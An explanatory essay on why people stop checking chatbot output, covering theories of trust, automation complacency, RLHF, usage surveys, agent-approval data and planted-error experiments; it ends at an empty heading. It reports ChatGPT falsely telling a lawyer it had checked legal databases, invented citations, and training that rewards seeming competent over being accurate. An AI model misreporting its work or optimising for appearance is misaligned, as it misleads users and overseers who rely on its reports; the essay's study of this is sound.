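# Why people stop checking what large language models tell them, and how training for perceived competence contributes

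## What it means to trust a model by not checking it

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and people use them to summarise documents, answer questions and write reports or software. The output is often right but sometimes wrong, so users have to decide each time whether to check it. With practice, many stop making that decision. Philosophers, engineers who study automation and machine-learning researchers have written about this habit, but they use "trust" to mean different parts of it.

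An analyst who has to brief her manager on a sixty-page audit uploads it to a chatbot, asks for a one-page summary and pastes the result into her briefing unread. This is *reliance* because she acted on the summary, and it would still be reliance if she had compared every figure with the source first. *Checking* means any act that could have revealed an error before the summary reached her manager, such as opening the audit at the relevant page or redoing a sum. She doesn't know whether she is guilty of *overreliance*, which requires that the summary was wrong and that a reasonable check would have caught the mistake. If the summary was accurate, she did not overrely, however careless she was. *Trust* is her attitude toward the summary, which she never thought to question.

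Her colleague, with the same summary and ten minutes to a deadline, might paste it in while worrying that it's wrong. He checks no more than she does, but he doesn't trust it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, likewise distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload or the operator's self-confidence can stop people from acting on their level of trust. Their example is the opposite case, in which operators trust a system and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it. Unchecked use is therefore evidence of trust but doesn't prove it.

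### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

The analyst's trust fits the kind C. Thi Nguyen described in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). For Nguyen, trusting something to do a job means having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. Trusting a source of information means not questioning the information it provides within some domain.

A person who trusts something in this way is disposed to accept at once that it will do its job, and also to deflect questions about that acceptance. Nguyen models this on the philosopher Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let anything deflect that intention. This kind of trust comes in degrees and can still give way, but an ordinary reason for doubt isn't enough to reopen the question.

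Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall relies on the rope for her life, but she keeps testing it and talking herself into believing in it. She may well know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still not trust hers. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off from just above their last anchor, over and over, until they are bored, then climb a little higher and do it again. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and give all their attention to the climb.

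The calendar on Nguyen's phone works the same way. He follows its alerts, and when there are none, he assumes he has nowhere to be. The analyst likewise accepted the figures in the summary and assumed that the other fifty-nine pages held nothing her manager needed to know. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong figures, which are at least on the page where someone might question them.

Nguyen also describes a case that fits a very common kind of chatbot user. Esi, a memory researcher, studies how memory fails and readily admits that her own does too. She still relies on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is without a second thought. Nguyen counts her as trusting her memory, because she questions memory in general but never the particular things she remembers. Someone who tells everyone that chatbots make things up, and then pastes in a chatbot's summary without checking it, trusts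 the chatbot in the same way. Asking people whether they think models are reliable will not reveal this kind of trust.

In Nguyen's account, the opposite of trust is distrust, an actively questioning attitude like that of a walker testing each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes. Nguyen places "non-trust", the philosopher Katherine Hawley's term, between the two. A person in this state doesn't look for problems but doesn't resist noticing them either. Most sensible advice about chatbots is probably meant to encourage non-trust.

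### Whether anyone can trust a tool

Many philosophers would say that the analyst relied on the chatbot without trusting it. The modern discussion starts from Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trust from mere reliance by whether we could feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, when let down. Suppose you walk past my door every day at five to noon and I use this as my signal to go and teach. If one day you don't come, I am disappointed but have no complaint against you. If you had promised to knock, I could feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes Baier's point with an alarm clock, which can only disappoint us. Philosophers have since argued about what makes betrayal possible, but the leading candidates, which are goodwill, commitment and responsiveness to being counted on, all belong to agents. On this view, if the analyst trusted anyone, it was the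 company behind the chatbot.

Nguyen accepts betrayal as the test of trust and argues that objects can meet it. People who have lived through earthquakes write of being betrayed by the ground, and people whose memory is going feel betrayed by it, even though no promise was made. He argues that we build some things so closely into our own thinking and acting that their failure feels like the failure of a part of ourselves. This is why steering that fails on the road upsets us in a way that a collapsing bookshelf, which is only annoying, does not. A climber wondering about an old rope wants to know what that particular rope has been through, not what its manufacturer intended, so her trust isn't really trust in the manufacturer. Nguyen doesn't offer his account as a replacement for the others. He thinks there are at least two forms of trust, and that people often extend both at once.

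The earthquake stories are good evidence of how people talk, but weaker evidence that they mean it literally. Nguyen more or less grants this, but says that even if the word is a metaphor, there must be a reason people use it. Whether it is a metaphor makes little difference to the question of checking, because philosophers who reserve trust for agents also tie it to monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that past some threshold, the more one monitors a person, the less one trusts them. Chatbots also blur the line between agent and tool. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point to the use of "I", the pause before an answer, and the words appearing one after another as though someone were typing. Users come to treat the system as a "quasi-other", less than a person but more than an object, and the researchers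 expect them to trust its answers more as a result.

### When not checking is reasonable

Nobody can check everything. A doctor relies on a journal article by researchers who relied on statisticians and on the engineers who built their instruments, and no patient could retrace even the first of these steps. For Nguyen, the point of the unquestioning attitude is that people have limited attention, and settling some matters frees it for others. Similarly, Lee and See say that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when it is too complex for its operator to understand fully. Verifying every line of a model's work would often take longer than doing the work oneself. So the analyst can't be faulted merely for not checking.

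If the analyst is at fault, it is because of how she acquired the attitude and where she applies it. Nguyen calls it gullibility to be too ready to let outside things into one's thinking, and he insists that this danger is inherent in trust, which saves effort by removing checks. Ilgner's climber tested the rope with every practice fall, which would have revealed a bad rope. If the analyst has pasted in fifty summaries without ever opening a source, she has no such record and knows only that she hasn't heard of an error yet. Her fault also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easy it was to check. Two minutes with the audit's table of findings is well spent if her manager is about to cut a department's budget based on the briefing, but wasted if the summary was only for her own curiosity.

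Even well-earned trust in a chatbot can become outdated. Its developer may retrain or adjust it between sessions, so a good record from last spring may belong to what is in effect a different system. In *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) raise a longer-term worry that handing so much thinking to language models could weaken people's ability to make reasoned decisions about trust in any setting, including about each other. This is a hypothesis for now, because they reasoned from a general model of trust and did not measure the effect in users.

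### Why the usual tests of a source work badly

A user who wants good reasons to trust a chatbot without checking it will probably begin with the tests she already applies to websites and strangers. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), discusses five of these tests and argues that chatbots undermine each of them to some degree. His examples come from ChatGPT in 2023.

One way to test a claim is to ask whether its source has any authority. Magnus holds that a chatbot cannot have any, because it has a map of what people say but no independent contact with what they are talking about. In the summer of 2023 a judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Asking ChatGPT was hardly a check, though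 the lawyer presumably thought it was. He had no reason to expect a different answer for a fake case than for a real one.

Style is also usually a fair clue, since someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Training on existing text breaks this link because it produces an expert's style whether or not the content is sound. Readers can still reject claims that are implausible. When Magnus asked about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader can tell from the name alone that two of the three are wrong. But plausibility gives little reason to believe a claim, since the chatbot may word a guess just as firmly.

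Another familiar method is to quiz the source on what one already knows and, if it does well, to believe it on the rest. This makes sense with a human expert, because her knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where one's own does. But ChatGPT could give Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then a flatly wrong one of the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. The remaining method is to compare several sources. Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little in his view, and a person who is going to consult conventional sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

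Parts of Magnus's argument are out of date. Chatbots now search the web, open databases and run code, and the claim that they have no model of anything except discourse is hard to reconcile with what they can do. They also link to sources, so at least the users who open the links can again check claims by authority and comparison. Magnus's points about style and neighbouring topics hold up better. They apply even to a capable model, as long as its competence is spread differently from a person's, because habits formed by judging people can then mislead users.

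Magnus is rather quick to set aside error rates as a basis for trusting a chatbot. He thinks a general error rate would mean little, because it varies with the model, the version, the topic and the wording of the request. That is right for chatbots in general, but somebody can measure how often one model gets one repeated task wrong. A measured rate comes close to the clearly explainable reason that Magnus himself demands before anyone trusts a chatbot.

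### Complacency and bias with older machines

Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. Lee and See use *misuse* for relying on automation where one shouldn't, and *disuse* for rejecting it where it would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Appropriate reliance depends partly on how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call *calibration* (Magnus uses the same word for quizzing a source on familiar ground). They also ask how specific the trust is, meaning whether the person distinguishes one function of a system from another. This matters a good deal for chatbots, because a user may be right to trust a chatbot's translation but not its page references.

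*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automatic system because it usually works. In a standard case, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a full day before it ran aground. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, so it need not be a sign of laziness. An analyst with three other briefings due is in that situation, and her workload is largely why she uses a chatbot.

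*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a decision aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice even though other evidence was available. Someone who pastes in a model's summary without checking it risks both, because the summary may leave out a problem or state something false.

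### How developers build a chatbot

Developers first train a model to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage. They compare each prediction with what actually came next and adjust the model's internal weights to reduce the difference, repeating this over an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but nothing in the procedure directs it to answer a question helpfully or to prefer a true continuation to a common one.

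Next comes preference training, which pushes the model towards outputs that people like better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual set-up they fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

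$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88 percent of raters would pick A. The model being trained then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, some have an AI system do part of the rating, and many also reward mathematics and code answers that pass an automatic test.

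The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the score only as far as raters notice it, for example by looking things up. A rater who instead reads both answers and picks the more impressive one rewards perceived competence, meaning how able the model seems, and the reward model will learn to predict that. The method allows this to happen, but how often it does is an empirical question.

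Product design is the last stage. The company writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to search and other tools, and decides what the user sees. Heersmink and colleagues compare a well-made chat window to a hammer in a practised carpenter's hand, because the user stops noticing the tool and attends only to the task. Designers generally count that as success, but it also means that little in the interface prompts users to question the answer. Users can rate the answer with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons without having checked it.

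### What is different about a language model

An autopilot or a paper-mill controller does only a few things, so its operators can learn where it is weak. This is harder with a chatbot, which will attempt almost any request. Heersmink and colleagues list translation, summary, code and general questions among the tasks of a single program, and a good record on one of these is a poor guide to how well it will do another. A chatbot's output can also be harder to check. A second instrument can confirm a ship's position, which is one quantity, but a page of summary may contain twenty claims that each need a separate check, and some of those checks would take longer than writing the page.

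Older machines could also fail without obvious signs, as the Royal Majesty's did, but a language model's errors come in the same fluent prose as everything else it produces. In August 2023 Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short essay, with references, on the extended mind, the idea in philosophy that notebooks and phones can be part of a person's thinking. One reference was to a 2018 article by a B. Hutchinson, "Cognitive scaffolding and the extended mind", with a journal, volume and page numbers. No such article exists. The researchers knew the field and saw this at once. They suspect that the name came from Edwin Hutchins, a prominent researcher in a neighbouring area. A newcomer could not have told from the reference itself that it was invented, because it had all the details a real one would have.

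## How to measure whether people check, and why they stop

A minute's search would have shown that the Hutchinson article doesn't exist, but it is harder to find out how many people do such searches. People check by opening a source, asking a colleague or considering whether a figure is plausible, and much of this leaves no record. Researchers can ask people what they do, or look for traces in browsing histories, conversation logs and software settings.

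### What people say they do

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They asked employees who used AI at work how often they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Of these employees, 24 percent answered "rarely" and 42 percent answered "sometimes" or more, for a total of 66 percent. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, restate that total as though two-thirds of employees had stopped checking, although it includes those who rarely skip the check. About 56 percent also said they verify AI output most of the time or always before using it. An employee who checks nine answers out of ten could truthfully be in both the 66 percent and the 56 percent.

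The results of smaller surveys depend heavily on the wording. F-Secure (2026), a security company, found that 29.9 percent of users regularly check a chatbot's answers and 35.5 percent rarely or never do. In the survey behind National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 17.4 percent of AI users said they always verify, and only about 12 percent said they rarely or never do. Neither is strong evidence, since the first comes from a company that sells security products and the second from a press release. Still, the share of people who rarely or never check differs threefold between the two, which is a good reason not to base an argument on any single survey figure.

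People also have a motive to overstate how often they check. Almost nine in ten of F-Secure's respondents said the responsibility was fully or mostly theirs, and someone who believes she ought to check may be reluctant to admit that she doesn't. Gillespie and colleagues think their own survey, though anonymous, may understate careless use for this reason. Self-reports are even less reliable when trust is an unquestioning attitude, because a person who never thought of questioning a summary has no decision to remember when surveyed.

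Open-ended questions are better at bringing out people's reasons. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, eleven written questions of this kind about hallucinations, which are outputs that sound plausible but are false. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70 to 80 percent for when the answer had to be correct. About 11 percent described adjusting their trust to the situation like this, which a single question about how often they check would not have revealed. But the questionnaire also changed some of the answers, because several participants first learned about hallucinations from its example and reported losing trust immediately.

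Interviews have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they work best alongside other evidence. Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, combined 53 interviews with a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers and logs of how staff used its coding tool. This allows at least a rough comparison between what people say and what they do.

### Clicks on sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing histories of 900 American adults in March 2025. About one in five Google results pages had an AI-written summary at the top. People clicked on a source in the summary on 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent for pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent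 for pages without one.

The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google showed one for 53 percent of searches of ten words or more but only 8 percent of one- or two-word searches, and someone who types the name of a shop probably wants the shop's website. The 1 percent figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it does depend on how Pew Research Center identified clicks. The researchers had only a list of the addresses each person visited, so they ran every search again in April, collected up to three sources from each summary, and counted a click if the next address on the list matched one of them. They would have missed readers who opened a fourth source, visited another page first, or checked the summary by running a second search.

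Because of these gaps, the researchers could have missed several times as many checks as they counted, and the rate would still be low. A low rate isn't necessarily bad, though, since the typical summary was 67 words long and many searches are about things nobody needs to verify.

Click data suggest that people overstate how often they open sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, 33 percent of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click through to the sources, 37 percent said "sometimes", and 28 percent said rarely or never. Even if the first group clicked on only one visit in ten and everybody else never clicked, the overall rate would be about 3 percent, three times what Pew Research Center recorded. The countries and methods differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the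 whole gap.

Newer click figures again come from surveys, and they depend heavily on who is counted. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), just 4 percent of people in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. But that is a share of all respondents, and only 9 percent of them use chatbots for news. Among those who do, Press Gazette reported from the same research, the figure is 42 percent, about ten times as high.

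People don't always click a source link to check the answer. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51 percent said they do it to get more detail, while The Decoder reports 44 percent for verifying facts and 43 percent for checking the source. In the 2025 survey, people who trusted AI search answers were more likely to say they always or often click (46 percent) than people who distrusted them (20 percent). The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to read further, or that those who click come to trust the answers because the sources support them, which would give their trust some basis.

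### What users write in the conversation

Researchers can use conversation logs to detect checking, but only when users do it in the chat. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) collected 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. A model marked which of eleven behaviours each conversation contained. Three of these behaviours are close to checking: pointing out missing context, checking facts, and questioning Claude's reasoning by asking for an explanation.

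In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the reasoning (3.1 points). The standard error on each gap is at most about 1.5 points at these sample sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three.

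The same users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, 13.4 points more likely to give examples, and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result over several messages. In the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. From that alone, one would expect more checking when there was an artifact.

One explanation Anthropic offers is that users treat a polished product as finished because it looks finished. The other explanations are less worrying. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, than in a legal analysis. Users may also check outside the chat by running the code, trying out the app or showing the draft to a colleague. They may also compare the output with what they already know without typing anything, a possibility Anthropic raises among the study's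 limitations.

The second innocent explanation is quite convincing for code, because running a program is usually a better check than asking a model to justify it. It is less convincing for written reports, which can't be tested that way. The published averages combine code and documents. If the drop were just as large for documents alone, the idea that polish discourages checking would look much stronger.

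The Index also leaves out many of the people who check least. Anthropic selected conversations with several exchanges, so an analyst who uploads an audit, asks for one summary and leaves would not be included. Also, some of the checking that logs record does little to catch errors. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real was questioning the output in the chat, but this didn't help him discover that they were fake.

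### Approvals and interruptions

Some models work as *agents*, which use tools to take actions, such as editing files or running code, as well as writing text. Users can check each action, watch the agent work and interrupt it if needed, or look only at the result. Their product settings and interruptions give some idea of which they do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent used mainly by programmers. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with about 5 percent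 among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise programming, because testing the finished code may reveal more than approving each action would. Figures from Anthropic's own staff give it some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models also improved over those months, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

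The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears. Once people stop approving each action, interrupting is the main way left to object before the agent finishes, so some increase is almost automatic. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input from them, as Anthropic acknowledges. And many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. About 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came because the user had enough help to carry on alone. If those proportions are the same for all users, interruptions that supplied context or corrections rose from 1.6 percent of turns to about 2.9 percent, and some of those only added information the user had left out.

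The rise may also partly reflect which users stayed, rather than a change in how individual users behaved. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent work with little oversight.

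So the study counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention altogether, but it can't show whether they supervise better or worse than beginners. An experiment could test this by planting errors in the agent's work on comparable tasks and measuring what share each group catches.

Approval settings are also becoming a poorer guide to trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that skips permission requests. People had to choose that mode, so their choice was some evidence of how much they trusted the agent. Since 14 August, new sessions on several plans have started by default in "auto mode", in which a second automatic system reviews the agent's actions. A user who approves nothing by hand may now just have kept the default settings. Manual approval does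 not prove that users check either, since they approve 97 percent of permission requests.

### How clean checks build the habit

None of these measures explains why people stop checking. One reason is that a run of good results is evidence that the model is reliable, so checking less is a sensible response.

Suppose the analyst decides to compare her chatbot's summaries with the audits themselves. She begins with no opinion about how often a summary contains an error, which means that she treats every error rate *p* between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so each clean check shifts her belief towards the low rates. Her best estimate is the average of all the possible rates, with more weight on those that fit her record better:

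$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The estimate is 50 percent before any checks, 5 percent after 18 checks that find no errors, and 1 percent after 98.

Suppose a user takes five minutes to check an answer, and an error she misses takes 100 minutes to fix later. Checking saves her time on average only while the chance of an error is above 5 percent, and after 18 clean checks her estimate of that chance has fallen to 5 percent. If an error would take 500 minutes to fix, she should keep checking until about the 98th answer. Anyone who notices that checks keep finding nothing will feel the same temptation to stop, even though nobody does this calculation.

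Even a careful user can stop checking too soon by bad luck. A chatbot that gets one summary in ten wrong will still produce 18 good ones in a row about 15 percent of the time. A user who finds no errors in 18 summaries and estimates an error rate of about 5 percent is also assuming that her checks catch every error. If they catch only half, the same result supports an estimate of about 10 percent.

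Finding an error should make people start checking again. With *k* errors in *n* checks, the estimated error rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so if the nineteenth summary is wrong, the estimate rises from 5 percent to 9.5 percent, and checking is worth five minutes again. Some evidence suggests that people do respond this way. Gillespie and colleagues found that average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 between 2022 and 2024 in the 17 countries with earlier data, and they suspect that workers had encountered more errors as they used the tools more. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, 31 percent reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations. But 49 percent said their trust hadn't changed, which is reasonable only if they already expected about as many errors as they found.

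Once the analyst stops checking, she will learn of an error that would make her start again only if someone else finds it. Her estimate of the error rate should therefore stay where it was. Suppose she uses another 80 summaries without auditing any of them and hears no complaints. She has still made only 18 checks, which support an estimate of 5 percent. If she counts the 80 unchecked summaries as successes, she will think she has 98 good results and an error rate of 1 percent, and she will grow more confident the longer she goes without checking.

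### When a clean record misleads

The arithmetic also holds only if the summaries she checks are like the ones she doesn't. People tend to check what is quick to check. Suppose three-quarters of the audits are short and routine, and the chatbot gets 1 percent of those summaries wrong. The rest are long and complicated, and it gets 20 percent of those wrong. The analyst checks only the short ones, since each takes five minutes and a long one would take an hour. After 98 checks that find no errors, she puts the error rate at 1 percent, which is right for the short audits. Across all her work it is nearly 6 percent, and almost nine in ten of the errors are in summaries she never checks.

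Something similar may be happening with agents. Anthropic also looked at software that other companies had built on Claude, and found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but neither makes an agent's good record on simple tasks better evidence of how it will do on hard ones.

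The analyst's record of checks can also mislead her when the model changes. Suppose the developer replaces the model after her 98 clean checks, and she then finds five errors in 20 checks of the new model's summaries. Adding these to her old record gives five errors in 118 checks and an estimated error rate of 5 percent, while the 20 new checks alone give 27 percent. The new model could just as well have been better than the old one, in which case her old record would have made her too cautious. The same problem arises when the task changes, for instance when she moves from summarising audits to asking which of their findings matter most. In either case she needs to start counting again, but her old estimate of 1 percent gives her little reason to make the first new check.

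## How to test whether people catch wrong answers

The analyst's logs might show how often she opened an audit, but not how many errors she missed, because nobody knows which of her summaries were wrong. Researchers get around this with *planted errors*, which are wrong outputs that they insert to see whether people notice them. They know where these errors are, so they can count the ones that people go on to use.

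### How a planted-error experiment works

Researchers choose questions with known answers and have one group of participants answer them alone. Without this baseline, they couldn't tell whether an AI assistant led someone to a wrong answer or the person would have given it anyway. Another group answers the same questions with an assistant, and the researchers randomly choose whether the assistant gives the right answer or a wrong one to each question. If they waited for the model to make mistakes, most of the mistakes would probably be on hard questions, where people do badly with or without help.

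Some of the assistant's answers have to be right. If they were all wrong, a participant who rejects everything would catch every planted error and seem careful, even though she would reject every right answer too.

Researchers also decide whether participants must ask for advice or see it automatically. Asking is closer to how people use a chatbot, but the people who ask may differ from those who don't. Showing everyone the advice avoids that problem and resembles the AI summary at the top of a search page.

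The *follow rate* is the share of cases in which people adopt the assistant's answer. When the answer is wrong, the remaining cases make up the *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers that people reject or correct. Researchers also compare people's accuracy with the baseline, ask how confident they are, and sometimes count how often they say "I don't know", since someone who can't check an answer can still decline to pass it on. The same design works when a coding tool suggests a dangerous command or when doctors in a clinical trial receive wrong advice.

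### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each of which is one person answering one question. The experiments used seven questions modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

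In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the assistant give a short explanation with either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Those with an assistant got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong.

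People who consulted the assistant followed it 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. They rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, but still only about one time in five. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8 percent figure covers only the trials where people consulted the assistant. They consulted it on 52.8 percent of the trials where it was set to be wrong, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all the trials where it was set to be wrong. Reporting that "80 percent of people follow wrong AI answers" leaves out the nearly half of these trials where people didn't consult it.

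Some of those errors would also have happened without the assistant. Suppose the people who consulted it would otherwise have got 46 percent right, like everyone else. Out of 100 consultations with a faulty assistant, 80 ended with a wrong answer, but about 54 would have done so anyway. The assistant therefore caused about 26 additional wrong answers. Since people consulted it on roughly half the trials, that would lower overall accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which matches the drop in the experiment.

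This also makes "surrender" hard to identify in any one person. Shaw and Nave inferred what people were doing from their answers, and the planted answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves. A participant who thought of 10 cents, asked the assistant to make sure and got the same answer would count as having surrendered, although she had tried to check. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it shows that the assistant made some answers worse, whatever people were thinking.

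Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the rest.

### When following the AI pays

With an assistant that was wrong about half the time, these participants still got roughly 51 percent of the questions right, about 5 points more than people working alone.

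A short calculation shows how bad the assistant could have been before access to it did harm. Let *a* be the share of questions it gets right. In rounded figures, people score 71 percent when it is right and 31 percent when it is wrong, and access breaks even when their average equals the 46 percent they would score alone:

$$71a + 31(1-a) = 46, \qquad a = \frac{46-31}{71-31} = 0.375$$

On these questions, access helped on average if the assistant was right more than 37.5 percent of the time (36 percent using the unrounded figures). This assumes that people would treat a better or worse assistant the same way, which is plausible as long as they can't tell how good it is.

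Someone who copies every answer is right exactly as often as the assistant, so she gains only if it is right more often than the 46 percent she scores on her own. The participants could gain from a less accurate assistant because they didn't consult it on nearly half the questions and rejected some of its wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and the break-even supports this. The participants didn't know the researchers had rigged the assistant. Anyone who had used ChatGPT would have expected it to solve a short puzzle far more often than 37.5 percent of the time, and with that expectation, relying on it was sensible.

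But the calculation only compares having an assistant with having none. The participants could also have checked the assistant's answer, which takes a few seconds for the bat and ball. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. At least some of these people were overrelying in the strict sense, since a reasonable check would have caught the error. It is hard to say how many, because some people who get such a puzzle wrong would get the check wrong too.

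### Whether people still say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The main question was whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose these questions because their assistant, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

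In Study 1a, people without AI abstained on 36 percent of the questions, and people who could ask the assistant abstained on 6 percent. The assistant failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment as Study 1b, with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time, people without AI abstained on 44 percent of the questions, and people who could ask the assistant abstained on 3 percent.

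In Study 2, when participants had no money at stake, access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while correct answers fell from 28 percent to 10 percent. "I don't know" answers fell from 17 percent to 1 percent, so wrong answers rose from about 55 percent of all questions to about 89 percent. Roughly half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", and half from people who would otherwise have been right.

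Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when they have a fluent answer available. A simpler explanation could be that people believed the assistant. Someone who thinks an answer is 76 percent likely to be right has little reason to write "I don't know", so she may have kept her usual threshold but trusted the assistant too much. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

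Part of the fall may also come from how the researchers counted abstentions. They included blanks and random typing, but a bored participant who sees an AI answer can type that instead. Without AI, the abstention rate for the same six questions ranged from 17 percent in Study 2 to 44 percent in Study 1b. The size of the effect therefore depends on the set-up, but abstention nearly vanished with AI in every experiment.

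In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question. Without stakes, abstention fell from 35 percent to 1 percent and correct answers fell from 27 percent to 7 percent. The results were similar in Study 3, where people had to ask for the advice and abstention fell from 32 percent to 2 percent. Having to ask may have made little difference because people in Study 3 asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions.

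Nearly all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people would have distinguished good advice from bad, and they don't give a break-even point. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on three stronger models. All three missed Monica's car but were often right about the other films, so people who followed one of them might well have scored higher than people working alone.

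### Time pressure, money and feedback

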